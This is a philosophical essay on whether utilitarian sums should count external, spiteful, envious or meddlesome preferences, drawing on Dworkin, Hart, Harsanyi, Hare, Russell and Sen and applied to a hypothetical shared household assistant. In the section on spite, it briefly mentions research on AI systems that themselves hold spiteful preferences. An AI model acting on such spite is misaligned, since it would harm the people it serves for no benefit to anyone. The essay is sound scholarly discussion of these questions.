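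Two better-known examples come from Dworkin's later essay *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), reprinted under a slightly different title in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). In one, a community's constitution gives everybody's preferences equal weight, but many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice as much as anyone else's. If the calculation includes this wish, Sarah gets much more than she otherwise would. Dworkin thinks this is as unacceptable as a constitution that openly gives her preferences double weight.

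The other example is a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. Dworkin argues that a utilitarian cannot be neutral about this wish, because utilitarianism requires officials to weigh everyone's preferences equally. It therefore implies that the Nazi's theory of justice is false and that officials should try to defeat it.

Dworkin makes separate charges in the book and the essay, and either could fail without the other. In *Taking Rights Seriously*, he calls including external preferences a form of double counting, which sounds like a mistake in arithmetic. In the essay, he argues that including them is self-contradictory because a procedure based on equality cannot give weight to the view that some people count for less.

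### Hart: nobody is counted twice

H. L. A. Hart disputes the first charge, double counting, in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979, reprinted in Nino's 1992 anthology *Rights*). Real double counting, he says, would be giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. In the swimming pool case, the swimmer's preference and the non-swimming neighbour's preference each count once. Hart argues that ignoring the neighbour's preference would be "undercounting", which is presumably as bad as counting it twice.

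A hostile external preference doesn't even look like double counting. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* gives avoiding double counting as Dworkin's reason for ignoring one person's wish that another be poor. But this wish opposes the other person's wish to be rich and doesn't repeat anybody else's, so if it is objectionable, the objection must be to what the person wishes for.

Hart also gave an example of external preferences helping an unpopular minority. England decriminalised sex between men in 1967, and Hart thought it quite possible that the disinterested support of liberal heterosexuals had tipped the balance against other heterosexuals who wanted to keep the ban. He could not see how the losing side had been denied equal treatment. He also rejected the idea that a minority that loses a vote is necessarily being told it is inferior. The message may only be "You and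 your supporters are too few." Members of the majority may think a practice sinful and still regard those who engage in it as their equals, and may even be acting out of concern for them.

Hart still thought that majorities may not ban whatever they like, because some freedoms matter too much in people's lives for any total of preferences to override them, even a total of purely personal ones. A tyrant who bans every religion does more wrong than one who bans a single faith, but he would not if the wrong in banning a religion were unequal treatment. Similarly, Carl's main complaint may be that he can't sleep, whatever part his flatmates' friendship played in that.

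### A preference is not quite a vote

Dworkin replied in the pornography essay. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes his explanation that the phrase "double counting" was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". Dworkin thus conceded the point about arithmetic, but he also answered the charge of undercounting. A man who has one vote and casts it for Sarah's success instead of his own has used it up, and he could fairly complain if officials threw it away. But in a utilitarian calculation, a man who reports that he wants Sarah to do well doesn't reduce the weight of his wishes for himself. He adds another preference to them, so his preferences as a whole play a larger part in the result.

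Dworkin is right about this if everyone's own well-being has a weight of 1, but wrong if each user's weights total 1, because Ana must then give up some of the weight on her own well-being to count Ben's, just as a voter would. If the assistant deleted the third of her influence that she gives to Ben, she would have two-thirds of a say while Carl kept a whole one. Hart's complaint about undercounting is therefore correct on that scale, unless the assistant returns the missing third to Ana.

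Even so, the problem of Sarah remains. Suppose 40 admirers each give her a third of their influence. None of them has more than one person's say, but Sarah's well-being now has a weight of more than 14 and each admirer's has a weight of two-thirds. Hart asks for an equal say over the decision, while Dworkin asks for equal consideration of how each person's life goes. When people care about one another, a sum can give them an equal say without giving their lives equal consideration. People normally expect an equal say from a vote. Dworkin's version fits better where the total is supposed to show how well an option serves everyone, because Sarah's popularity is no evidence that she has more to gain.

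### Is there a contradiction?

The charge of self-contradiction is more ambitious, and probably goes too far. Dworkin is right that a utilitarian must reject the Nazi's theory, since it and utilitarianism are rival theories of how much weight people should have. But a utilitarian can reject a theory and still count the satisfaction its followers would get from seeing it carried out, just as an election official who believes in democracy can count the ballots of a party that wants to abolish elections.

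*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (O'Connor, *Utilitas*, 1994) raises a similar doubt about Dworkin's argument. Suppose that a utilitarian procedure counts the Nazi's preference and the Nazi wins. His policy is then justified on the ground that it satisfies the most preferences. This isn't the justification he believes in, so the procedure gives him what he wants while undermining his theory's claim to be true. Although this does little for his victims, the procedure doesn't contradict itself.

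Chang also finds no strict contradiction. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, for example, argue against giving fairness any independent weight in policy, but would count people's "tastes for fairness" like any other tastes. Chang still thinks this position is awkward. Officials who follow it have to find out how popular moral views are, and may have to make some people worse off in their own lives to satisfy a view that the officials consider false, only because it is popular.

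Even if Dworkin had found a contradiction, it would apply only to preferences about how much people should count. Sarah's admirers, as he describes them, have such a preference. They want her wishes to count double in political decisions, which is a strange thing to want, however fond of her they are. Ana just wants Ben to have a nice kitchen, and she has no theory about how much weight he should have in the household budget. Chang imagines a white man who takes pleasure in the success of black people but more pleasure in the success of white people, because he identifies with them more readily. He needn't believe that anyone is inferior, so his preference doesn't compete with utilitarianism as a theory.

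Chang would still exclude this man's preference, because it is partial between other people, while the ideal behind utilitarianism is an impartial observer with equal concern for everyone. Chang's argument seems better than the one from contradiction, and it applies to Ana and Ben. But it depends heavily on the first step of Dworkin's original argument, that the sum is attractive because of equality. Harsanyi, who had earlier included altruistic preferences in social utility, also came to agree with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences.

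### Testing the first two steps

Some people adopt a weighted sum for reasons other than treating people as equals. Harsanyi's theorem derives the sum from coherence and respect for unanimity, and it permits unequal weights. Others argue from what a self-interested person would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and such a person might well want their affections to count. Chang cites the philosopher Eric Rakowski, who says that utilitarians abandon their motivating idea if they exclude external preferences. Chang replies that the motivating idea could instead be equal concern. It could, but a designer has to decide whether it is, and one who chose the sum for its mathematical properties hasn't yet done so.

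The second step, that external preferences make people's success depend on what others think of them, is plainly true, but it is less clear why this is worse than depending on other people's tastes. Kaplow and Shavell observe that a widespread taste for music helps people born with musical talent. Similarly, Carl could lose the kitchen vote to two keen cooks who disliked each other. Chang answers that the music lover doesn't care who benefits and helps musicians only as a by-product, whereas a wish based on affection or contempt is aimed at particular people. That difference is real, but Carl ends up equally tired whichever kind of preference outvotes him.

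### Respect for autonomous preferences

Another approach is to ask where a preference came from instead of whom it is about. Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, argues that a state respects its citizens as persons partly by helping them satisfy their autonomous preferences. Roughly, a preference is autonomous if it is properly the person's own and not, say, the result of manipulation or compulsion. Valdman holds that whatever makes a preference autonomous also makes it worthy of respect, and he rejects Dworkin's view that only preferences for one's own enjoyment deserve respect.

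The autonomy view has some advantages. Many people care more about a child, a cause or a stretch of coastline than about most of what happens to themselves, and ignoring what they care about most is an odd way to show them respect. The view also gives a reason to be suspicious of some personal preferences. A woman whose family taught her from childhood to expect very little may ask for very little, and under Dworkin's distinction her request would be counted without further scrutiny because it is personal.

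But people can be autonomous and vicious. A man might reflect for years, with all the facts and no pressure from anyone, and conclude that his brother deserves to be miserable. If wishes earn respect by being autonomous, his does too. Valdman describes the state's obligation as prima facie, meaning that other considerations can override it, so he can say that the brother's interests come first. An overridden wish still has some weight, though, so anyone who thinks this one should have none needs a further reason.

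The brother's own autonomy may be that reason. O'Connor mentions that the philosopher Joel Feinberg defended excluding moralistic preferences on the ground that moralistic laws take away their victims' control over their own lives. Autonomy is therefore a reason to take seriously what the man wants, but also a reason not to let him decide how his brother lives. The second reason seems stronger, because a person can be fully in charge of his own life without any help in arranging someone else's. But this argument brings back something close to Dworkin's distinction between preferences about oneself and preferences about others.

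### Personal preferences that rest on external ones

Some preferences seem to be both personal and external. A white student may want to study among white people. His preference seems personal because it concerns the people he will spend three years with, but he may have it only because he is prejudiced against black people. Dworkin calls such a preference parasitic on an external one and excludes it. Otherwise, a prejudiced majority could have its preference for segregation counted by describing it as a preference about its own comfort.

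Dworkin still counts some preferences that refer to other people. He counts the preference of an applicant who merely wants fewer competitors because, as Hart explains, the applicant regards other people's exclusion only as a means to his own ends. A wish to exclude people therefore counts if it comes from self-interest but not if it comes from contempt. A utilitarian would have to trust that the losses to the excluded people outweigh the self-interested applicant's gain.

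The rule also excludes preferences that nobody would want to exclude. Dworkin considers someone who wants less of a good provided that others will have more. He concludes that this wish is parasitic too, and that a defensible utilitarian argument can't count it any more than it can count a less attractive one. According to Chang, if an ascetic's wish to live simply has no weight, a planner has a reason to get him to consume more. The planner also has a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling, because their satisfaction rests on their convictions and only the time and trouble would count. Dworkin surely didn't want this, but Chang argues that his notion of welfare supports it. Kaplow and Shavell add the example of an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the fee alone, but does so because she likes to please an audience. Leaving out her pleasure would imply that she should stay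 at home.

We can't distinguish the white student's wish from the ascetic's by asking whether each would survive without the external preference behind it. The student's wish would disappear if he lost his prejudice, and the ascetic's would also disappear if he stopped caring about other people.

Chang proposes to let people's moral views affect what they want for themselves, and to exclude these views only when they are preferences about how others should live. The ascetic's wish to live simply then counts, as does the environmentalist's wish to recycle. Chang would count a person's wish not to encounter public displays of pornography, even if the wish has moral grounds, but not the same person's wish that nobody look at pornography in private. The rule works fairly well for the vegetarian flatmate. If the smell of frying bacon disgusts her only because she thinks that killing animals is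 wrong, the disgust is still hers, and an assistant can count it when deciding who cooks when. The assistant would not count her preferences about what her flatmates eat in their own rooms.

It works less well for the white student. His wish concerns his own surroundings, but satisfying it means keeping other people out of the class. That can't be the whole objection, because a student who wants a quiet library also makes demands on other people. Nor does every wish to study with people of one's own race express contempt. A black student may not want to be the only black student in the room. The prejudiced student's wish is objectionable because of both his reason for it and what the people he wants to avoid would lose. This supports Hart's view that the problem is a preference's content, and that its being external is only a rough sign of the problem.

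### Moral and political convictions

Most moral and political convictions are external preferences, including admirable ones. Chang points out that Dworkin's argument about logical space would exclude preferences based on any theory other than utilitarianism, so it would rule out the egalitarian preferences of John Rawls's followers along with the Nazi's. Hart mentions the paradox that rights would depend on other people's prejudices. On Dworkin's account, people need a right to a particular freedom because prejudice is likely to tip the vote against it, so they have fewer rights as their society becomes more tolerant.

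When Dworkin published an early version of his argument in *The New York Review of Books*, a lawyer named Michael Winger wrote in to object that arguments for welfare programmes and charity must depend on external preferences. But they don't have to. Poor people want food and heating for themselves, and these personal preferences may justify a programme even if we don't count the preferences of sympathetic taxpayers. In the same way, children's hunger can justify free school lunches even if we don't count the support of childless taxpayers.

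Voting is harder to deal with, since a ballot doesn't record the voter's motives. Dworkin accepted that democracies can't separate the two kinds of preference, and proposed rights as protection in areas where external preferences seem likely to decide the outcome. He thought laws limiting working hours or setting a minimum wage were safe, because external preferences were unlikely to be behind them. Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, doubts this. Many people who support a minimum wage will never earn it, and support it because they think it just. Regan suggests that in a large and varied democracy almost every law owes something to external preferences, which are decisive as often as not. He also quotes Dworkin's later remark that people "will vote their external preferences", for instance by choosing legislators who share their theories of justice. If so, the likely presence of external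 preferences can't by itself identify the laws that violate someone's rights.

A more promising approach is to treat convictions as reasons rather than as quantities of desire. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Chang cites, thought it would be rather eccentric for a utilitarian to use Barry's judgment about social welfare as an input to the utilitarian's own. Someone who says that factory farming is wrong is offering a reason, and a good reason doesn't get better when a second flatmate agrees. She might be a little insulted if the household assistant recorded her view as a mild food preference. The assistant can leave her conviction out of the sum and still take it seriously as long as the flatmates can argue about it and change what they have asked the assistant to do, but if they can't, leaving it out silences her.

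### From a state to a shared flat

Dworkin derived his conclusion from governments' duty to treat their citizens with equal concern and respect. Flatmates have no such duty to each other in most of what they do. If Ana bakes a cake for Ben's birthday and forgets Carl's, Carl may be hurt, but she has not violated his rights. Families, too, are expected to favour some people outside the family over others.

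Unlike Ana, a shared assistant also acts for Carl. It spends his money and has some control over whether he sleeps. People in comparable roles have duties of fairness even though they aren't governments. An office manager who gave the best desks to the most popular staff, for example, would be doing the job badly. How much fairness an assistant owes may depend on how easily the people who lose out can leave. Carl could perhaps stop sharing the assistant, while an employee whose company uses one to assign shifts may have to accept its decisions or find another job.

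The argument about the Nazi is much weaker here, because a program that books a plumber isn't defending a theory of justice. Users may also agree to give weight to their affections, as a couple with children probably would, and someone who understood and accepted that arrangement has much less to complain about. But if Carl joined on the understanding that everyone would count equally, and he loses the soundproofing because of his flatmates' friendship, he can make Dworkin's complaint in full without claiming that anyone was counted twice.

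Dworkin's contrast between votes and preferences is also useful in a household. Suppose Ana has the use of the car on Saturday and wants Ben to have it. The assistant should let her give it to him, and a rule against external preferences should not prevent this. She is giving up something of her own, and Carl is no worse off than if she had driven the car herself. The case is different if nobody has a claim to the car yet, Ben and Carl both want it, and Ana supports Ben without giving anything up. The assistant can allow the gift in the first case and still refuse to let Ana's fondness for Ben count against Carl in the second.

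## Spite, malice and envy

Spite, like fondness, can leave Carl without sleep. Suppose now that Ben has not forgiven Carl, and, setting aside Ben's friendship with Ana for now, that the only caring weight in the flat is Ben's −0.5 for Carl. Under plan P, the kitchen refit, Ana and Ben have 4 each and Carl has 0, so all-in utility totals 8. Under plan Q, the soundproofing, Carl has 10, but this lowers Ben's all-in utility by 5, so the total is 5. An assistant that adds up all-in utility therefore refits the kitchen, although the soundproofing would bring more personal well-being, 10 against 8.

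Giving every user the same total weight cancelled out mutual altruism, but it makes things worse here. Ben's weights of 1 and −0.5 add up to 0.5, and dividing by that sum gives him a weight of 2 for himself and −1 for Carl. The kitchen then wins by 12 to 0, so Ben gains from his grudge. If we ignore the minus sign when adding up his weights, he gets ⅔ for himself and −⅓ for Carl, and the two plans tie.

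### How many people it takes

One resentful flatmate can do only so much damage, but ill will adds up. Say that a harm costs its victim L units and that each of N onlookers gains s units from it. The sum favours the harm once Ns is greater than L, or in other words once

N > L/s

If a public humiliation reduces a colleague's welfare by 100 units and everyone who dislikes him gets 0.4 units of satisfaction from it, 251 such people are enough to outweigh his loss. Halving the weight on their satisfaction only raises the threshold from 250 to 500. Chang concludes that a theory has to exclude such satisfaction entirely, since a theory that only discounts it would still justify persecution if there were enough persecutors per victim.

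In the linear caring model, the number of people whose spite would outweigh the victim's loss, L, doesn't depend on the size of that loss. Each person with a caring weight of −w for the victim gains wL from the harm, so the threshold is 1/w people. With a weight of −0.01, 101 people are enough to outweigh the loss of a parking space or the loss of a leg. When the number of such people, N, is above the threshold, the victim's effective weight, 1 − Nw, is below zero, and the assistant would make the victim worse off even if nobody's own life improved.

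The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence a prejudiced majority finds very disagreeable. A utilitarian calculation might well favour removing the minority. In Amartya Sen's two-person example, a government can tax a rich person and give the money to a poor one, or it can let the poor person enjoy torturing the rich one. If both people end up with the same utilities either way, a theory based only on utilities gives no reason to prefer the tax.

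### Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi, whose theorem allows all of this, didn't accept it. He explained why in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). The essay starts from a principle of preference autonomy, under which only a person's own wants and preferences can ultimately determine what is good or bad for that person. Harsanyi then makes two corrections to the preferences people actually show.

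Harsanyi first replaces actual preferences with informed ones. In this essay he calls them "true" preferences, and they require the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a fit state of mind. He then excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they are true in this sense. He argues that all our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of sheer malice. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", because the hostile part of it has no claim to be considered.

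Harsanyi elsewhere called the result a "censored utility function". Some economists who study crime do something similar. Chang cites George Stigler's suggestion that a criminal's gain doesn't count as a gain to society once society has branded it illicit. This gives a clear test, but a poor one if society has branded the wrong things illicit. Harsanyi admitted that he had no general test. He mentioned the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we need to respect only legitimate interests but offered no clear criterion for them. Harsanyi said that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarianism.

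### Does the exclusion follow from the theory?

It doesn't follow from the first correction. Some grudges do rest on mistakes. If the landlord kept the deposit and Ben wrongly blames Carl, better information would end the resentment. But Ben could know everything about the deposit, think it over calmly and still want Carl to sleep badly. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi says that people's informed preferences differ only because their attitudes differ, and malice is an attitude. He also names two standards for judging a preference, the person's own informed preferences and other people's morally protected interests, and a well-informed grudge meets only the first.

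Regan (1985) argues in *On Preferences and Promises* that even the first correction is hard to explain on Harsanyi's terms. He accepts correcting a mistake about means. If Jones wants to go to Chicago only to see Brown, and Brown has moved to Los Angeles, Jones has no real reason to go. The difficulty arises when information would change what someone wants for its own sake. If satisfying preferences is what matters, it is unclear why we should satisfy a preference the person doesn't have and frustrate one they do. The obvious answer, that people get more enjoyment from satisfying informed preferences, isn't always true, and it implies that enjoyment is the real good, which is the view preference theories were meant to replace. Excluding malice departs further from preference autonomy, because it isn't even meant to benefit the person whose preference it removes.

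Harsanyi's case for excluding spiteful preferences therefore depends on goodwill. The argument is appealing, but it leaves out a step. An observer who wishes both flatmates well could be glad that Ben is pleased and sorry that Carl is tired, and could then compare the two. Utilitarians treat two drivers who want the same parking space this way, although helping one also hurts the other. To give Ben's pleasure no weight at all, the observer needs a further premise, that goodwill towards a person doesn't extend to that person's ill will. Many people would accept this premise, but the theorem doesn't contain it. Harsanyi says that reason alone can't prove a commitment to goodwill, and that moral argument is possible only between people who already share some such commitment. A designer who adopts the weighted sum because it is coherent and respects unanimity has to add the exclusion separately.

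It is also unclear why the premise should support counting all goodwill. Ana's affection for Ben is friendly but hardly general, since it leaves out Carl. Harsanyi's later view, that all external preferences should be excluded, avoids this difficulty.

A better reason for treating goodwill and ill will differently is that only ill will can give the assistant a reason to harm someone when nobody's own life goes better. If no caring weight is negative, everyone's effective weight stays positive, so the assistant can prefer one plan to another only if the preferred plan makes at least one person's own life go better. Goodwill can still divert benefits to popular people, but if three people each had a weight of −0.5 for Carl, his effective weight would be −0.5, and the assistant would have a reason to break his headphones. This argument supports removing negative weights whatever one thinks of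 the positive ones. In the flat, though, that alone would not help Carl, because Ana and Ben's friendship would still give them the kitchen by 12 to 10.

### Hare: count it, because it will lose

Sen and Williams also reprint an essay by R. M. Hare, a utilitarian who would exclude no desires. Hare argues that someone making a moral judgment must imagine being in the position of each person affected, with that person's desires in place of their own, and ask what they would then want done. He treats an ideal as one more desire, which counts the same whoever holds it. He accepts that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it were so intense that it outweighed all their suffering, but he thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had such a desire.

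He gives three reasons why it is safe to count a sadist's desires. The victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can often find substitute pleasures or even be cured, and indulging them has enormous side effects. We feel that sadistic desires should have no weight because our moral feelings developed for ordinary cases. J. J. C. Smart similarly held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadism repels us because sadists in our world always do harm. Hare later added that it is better to push institutions towards getting people to give up harmful desires, and to hope that those people will change. Kaplow and Shavell also suggest that refusing to satisfy such preferences could change them and so raise welfare in the long run.

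As advice about sadists, much of this is sensible. It fails as a general defence for several reasons.

The most familiar objection is that enough Nazis could together outweigh their victims even if none of them were a fanatic of heroic intensity. Harsanyi made this objection to Hare in 1988, and Chang repeats it, adding that the necessary ratio may not be far-fetched when the victims are few and ethnic hatred is as violent as it has been historically. Replying that the haters might change doesn't help much, because persecuting the minority would be just as wrong if the hatred were permanent.

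Ill will can also decide a case even when it doesn't outweigh its victim's loss. Ben loses 5 units when Carl gains 10, as Hare would predict, but Ben's grudge still deprives Carl of the soundproofing because Carl's claim also has to compete with two people's ordinary wish for a kitchen. Chang's examples of laws on segregation, immigration and homosexuality work in the same way. Prejudice could tip a fairly close decision without amounting to a monstrous desire.

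Hare would reply that we shouldn't run such calculations in daily life. He distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. An archangel with unlimited time and information could work out the best action in each case, but people are ignorant, rushed and prone to special pleading, so they do better to follow fairly simple principles, chosen for their results in the cases people actually meet. This is a good reason for a person not to act on the sum, but an assistant that maximises the sum every month is attempting the archangel's calculation with only a household's information. By Hare's own advice, its designer should probably give it a few simple principles, and "ignore users' spite" is a strong candidate. Without that rule, users would gain by nursing grudges or inventing them, much as people can gain by making threats in bargaining.

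A follower of Hare and a follower of Harsanyi might therefore build the same assistant. They would still disagree about the rule, because Hare's follower would drop it if it did more harm than good.

### Paying to hurt a stranger

How much this matters depends on how common ill will is, which economists have tried to measure with games in which players can destroy each other's money. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes a basic version of one of them, the joy-of-destruction game. Two players receive $10 each, and each can pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money. A self-interested player would never pay. The partner has done nothing to deserve the loss, unlike in experiments where people pay to punish somebody for breaking a norm.

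Sebastian Prediger and colleagues studied herders in southern Namibia and found that 40% of those from low-yield rangelands destroyed their partner's money, compared with about 23% of those from high-yield areas. Edge connects the difference with scarcity and competition. That may be right, but the herders were not randomly assigned to their land, so the two areas may differ in other ways. If scarcity does increase ill will, a shared assistant will encounter most of it when resources are short, which is also when a small influence can change the decision.

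In the caring model, if we measure well-being in dollars, a player in the basic game would pay $1 to destroy $5 of a partner's money only if their weight for the partner is below −0.2. Ben would pay. A player with a weight of −0.1 would keep the dollar and look harmless, but 11 people with that weight would be enough to push a victim's effective weight below zero. So the share of people who burn money may understate the ill will that could enter the total when many people's preferences are added together.

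The rate of burning may also overstate malice, because players can burn for other reasons. A player who burns alone finishes with $9 against the partner's $5, and might simply like to win. A player who expects to be burned may burn too, so that both finish with $4 rather than $5 against the partner's $9. The choice alone doesn't show whether someone acted from malice, competitiveness or fear.

Edge's example from outside the laboratory is even more mixed. Edward Miguel found that murders of supposed witches in rural Tanzania double when crops fail. The victims are typically elderly women, and the killers are relatives who blame them for the crop failure and will have one fewer person to feed. Hunger and a false belief could explain much of this without spite.

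### Four feelings that look alike

Harsanyi's list groups several different attitudes, each of which could give Ben a weight of −0.5 for Carl. They would lead to different reactions if Carl got his soundproofing and Ben then got a bedroom just as quiet. If Ben is spiteful, he would still mind that Carl is sleeping. If he is envious, he would now be content, because he minded that Carl had something better. If his concern is positional, he would not be happy until his own room was quieter than Carl's. If he resents a real wrong, because Carl did keep Ben's share of the deposit, he would still want his money back.

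**Spite.** The case for excluding a preference is strongest for spite, because only harm to somebody else can satisfy a spiteful wish. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating other people's preferences, meaning one held for its own sake. That report is about AI systems that are themselves spiteful, but an assistant that added Ben's spite to its objective would act on it just as effectively, even with no grudge of its own against Carl.

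If the assistant excludes Ben's preference, it still has to decide what to do about his feelings. If he lies awake furious that Carl is asleep, he is worse off in his own life, and on Ng's distinction between minding and merely wanting, his misery is part of x(Ben). Counting it against Carl would bring the threshold back, since the members of Williams's prejudiced majority are presumably unhappy too. Ignoring it seems callous. The assistant could perhaps count Ben's misery as a reason to help him without making Carl worse off, such as by booking Ben an evening out, but not as a reason to keep Carl awake. Anyone who thinks that all suffering counts equally will find this arbitrary, which is a real drawback of excluding the preference.

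**Resentment at a wrong.** Here Harsanyi's exclusion is too broad. Ben's wish to have his deposit back is a justified personal preference. He may also want Carl to admit what he did, which is a fair thing to want from a flatmate. Only his wish for Carl to suffer looks like malice. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, notes that even revenge helps to keep members of a community in line, but thinks that a policy of deterrence and prevention could do this equally well. Such a policy weighs the harm to the offender against the benefit to everyone else. An assistant could do the same on a small scale by taking the missing money out of Carl's share of the budget. The right amount depends on what Carl took, not on Ben's anger or Ana's anger on his behalf.

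**Envy.** An envious person may have noticed something unfair. If Carl has had the last four improvements to the flat, Ben's complaint that Carl always does better is also a complaint about how the assistant shares things out. When Ben has less, his envy is hard to tell apart from a concern for equality. The two differ when Ben is ahead, because an egalitarian would still object to the gap. They also differ over plans that would close the gap by spoiling Carl's room without improving Ben's. The assistant has good reason to give no weight to Ben's wish for such a plan. But the sum doesn't measure gaps, so if the assistant leaves envy out of it, people need another way to raise the question of fairness.

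**Positional concern.** Wanting to come first needn't involve any ill will, and rank is often useful. A job applicant, for example, needs to be better than the other applicants, not just good. If Ben asks the assistant to help him practise chess so that he can beat Carl, it would be silly to refuse just because Carl would lose. Concern about rank can still cause trouble in public decisions. Edge cites Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues, who found "last place aversion" among people near the bottom of the income distribution, who oppose redistribution because it might let those below catch up or overtake them. Counting that fear would protect their lead at the expense of the poorest, so an assistant that shares out benefits should at least give less weight to someone's wish to stay ahead of a poorer person than to the poorer person's needs.

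### Russell's thumb on the scales

Russell uses the same linear model for two people, Alice and Bob. He calls the caring weight a "caring factor", and a preference with a negative factor "negative altruism", which he distinguishes from greed. A greedy Alice takes some of Bob's pie because she wants more pie, while a negatively altruistic Alice is happier when Bob has less, even if she gets none of his pie. After quoting Harsanyi's argument from goodwill, Russell agrees that designers may reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" against such preferences.

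He is less sure about envy and pride, by which he means pleasure in being better off than someone else. He thinks they are much more common than sadism, and retells a story he heard from the economist Jeffrey Sachs. After a major flood in Bangladesh, Sachs met a farmer who had lost his home, land, livestock and child. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

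A note in the book gives a formula, which Russell calls somewhat oversimplified. Write C for how much Alice cares about Bob, E for her envy and P for her pride, with both of the last two applying to the difference between their levels of well-being. Then

u(Alice) = (1 + E + P) x(Alice) + (C − E − P) x(Bob)

Envy and pride therefore lower the weight Alice gives to Bob's well-being, just as malice would, but they also raise the weight she gives to her own, which malice doesn't. If C is 0 and E + P is 0.5, Alice has a weight of 1.5 for herself and −0.5 for Bob. An assistant that filtered out only the negative weight would still count her well-being one and a half times, so it would also have to reset her own weight to 1.

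If Bob is exactly as envious and proud as Alice, no filter is necessary. The extra weight each person gives themselves cancels the weight the other takes away, so the sum is x(Alice) + x(Bob). The sum is distorted when one of them cares more about who is ahead. If only Alice cares, the effective weights are 1.5 for her and 0.5 for Bob, so Bob loses out for not caring.

Russell considers giving envy and pride little or no weight, but sees some difficulties. One is that an assistant may not be able to tell them apart from a lack of affection. Suppose Alice cares about Bob with a factor of 0.5 and has an E + P of 0.25. Her weights are then 1.25 for herself and 0.25 for Bob, a ratio of five to one. Another Alice, with no envy or pride and a caring factor of 0.2, has weights in the same ratio and so makes the same choices. Removing envy and pride would leave the first Alice with a caring factor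 of 0.5 and the second with 0.2, but an assistant could not tell from their choices which Alice was which.

He also worries about what would be lost if an assistant gave no weight to envy and pride. People draw self-esteem from how they compare with others and from the standing of groups they belong to, such as a profession, nation or football team. Envy and pride may be essential to self-esteem, especially in their more positive forms, admiration for others and self-respect. An assistant that ignored this would misjudge how well its users' own lives were going. This is a reason to include Alice's self-respect in x(Alice), but hardly a reason to count her preference that Bob have less.

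The formula is probably also wrong to apply E whether Alice is behind Bob or ahead of him, since people seldom envy those who have less. If Alice envies Bob only when she is behind, her weight for him changes when she overtakes him, and a designer can't remove her envy by deleting a fixed number. People also tend to compare what they can see. If Alice notices Bob's new car but not the extra shifts that paid for it, she may envy him even if his life is going worse than hers.

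## Meddlesome preferences and Sen's liberal paradox

Ana and Ben can stop Carl from doing something he enjoys even if they have no special fondness for each other and wish him no harm. Suppose all the caring weights between the flatmates are zero, and Carl likes to watch gory horror films in his own room, with headphones on and the door shut. The films are worth 3 units to him. Ana thinks they are bad for his character, and Ben thinks nobody should enjoy watching cruelty, so the thought of Carl watching them lowers each one's utility by 2 units. Carl's habit changes the sum of all-in utility by 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. An assistant that manages the flat's subscriptions and maximises the sum will therefore cancel his horror film subscription.

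Ana and Ben are meddlesome but not spiteful. A spiteful flatmate would welcome anything that spoiled Carl's evening, whereas Ana and Ben would be delighted if he took up chess instead and enjoyed it just as much. They object to what Carl does, not to how well his life goes, so their dislike needs a separate term in their utilities. An assistant that deleted every negative caring weight would still cancel the films, because none of the weights here are negative.

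As with spite, very mild feelings are enough to change the outcome in a larger group. If one of 40 people in an office has a private habit worth 3 units to them, the habit lowers the group's total once each of the others minds it by 0.08 units. Many people would say the total is irrelevant because the decision belongs to the person whose habit it is. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that a person's independence in what merely concerns himself is "of right, absolute". Amartya Sen showed that even a much weaker principle than Mill's is hard to combine with respect for unanimous preferences.

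### The theorem and its proof

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered rules that turn everyone's rankings of the options into a collective comparison of any two of them. He imposed three conditions on these rules.

1. Unrestricted preferences: the rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. The Pareto condition: if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
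3. Minimal liberalism: at least two people each decide at least one private matter. For each of them, there is a pair of options that the rule always ranks as that person does, whatever the others want.

The pair might be two states of the world that differ only in whether your walls are pink or white. If you prefer pink, the rule ranks pink higher, even if all your neighbours prefer white. Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always leave a best option to choose.

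Sen's example has two people, a prude and a lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The prude doesn't want to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd enjoy it. The lewd wants to read it, but would prefer that the prude have to read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
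| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

The contradiction takes three steps.

1. "Nobody reads" and "prude reads" differ only in what the prude reads, so he decides between them, and "nobody reads" ranks higher.
2. "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what the lewd reads, so he decides, and "lewd reads" ranks higher.
3. Both of them prefer "prude reads" to "lewd reads", so by the Pareto condition "prude reads" ranks higher.

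The rankings go round in a circle, and whichever option we choose, another one beats it.

The proof applies beyond the book example. Suppose one person decides between *a* and *b*, another decides between *c* and *d*, and all four options are different. Since preferences are unrestricted, we can give the first person the ranking *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* and the second person the ranking *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Anyone else can have any ranking that puts *d* above *a* and *b* above *c*. Then *a* beats *b* by the first person's right, *b* beats *c* because everyone agrees, *c* beats *d* by the second person's right, and *d* beats *a* because everyone agrees. If the two pairs share an option, the cycle has three steps, as with the book. If both people have a right over the same pair, there is a contradiction whenever they disagree about it.

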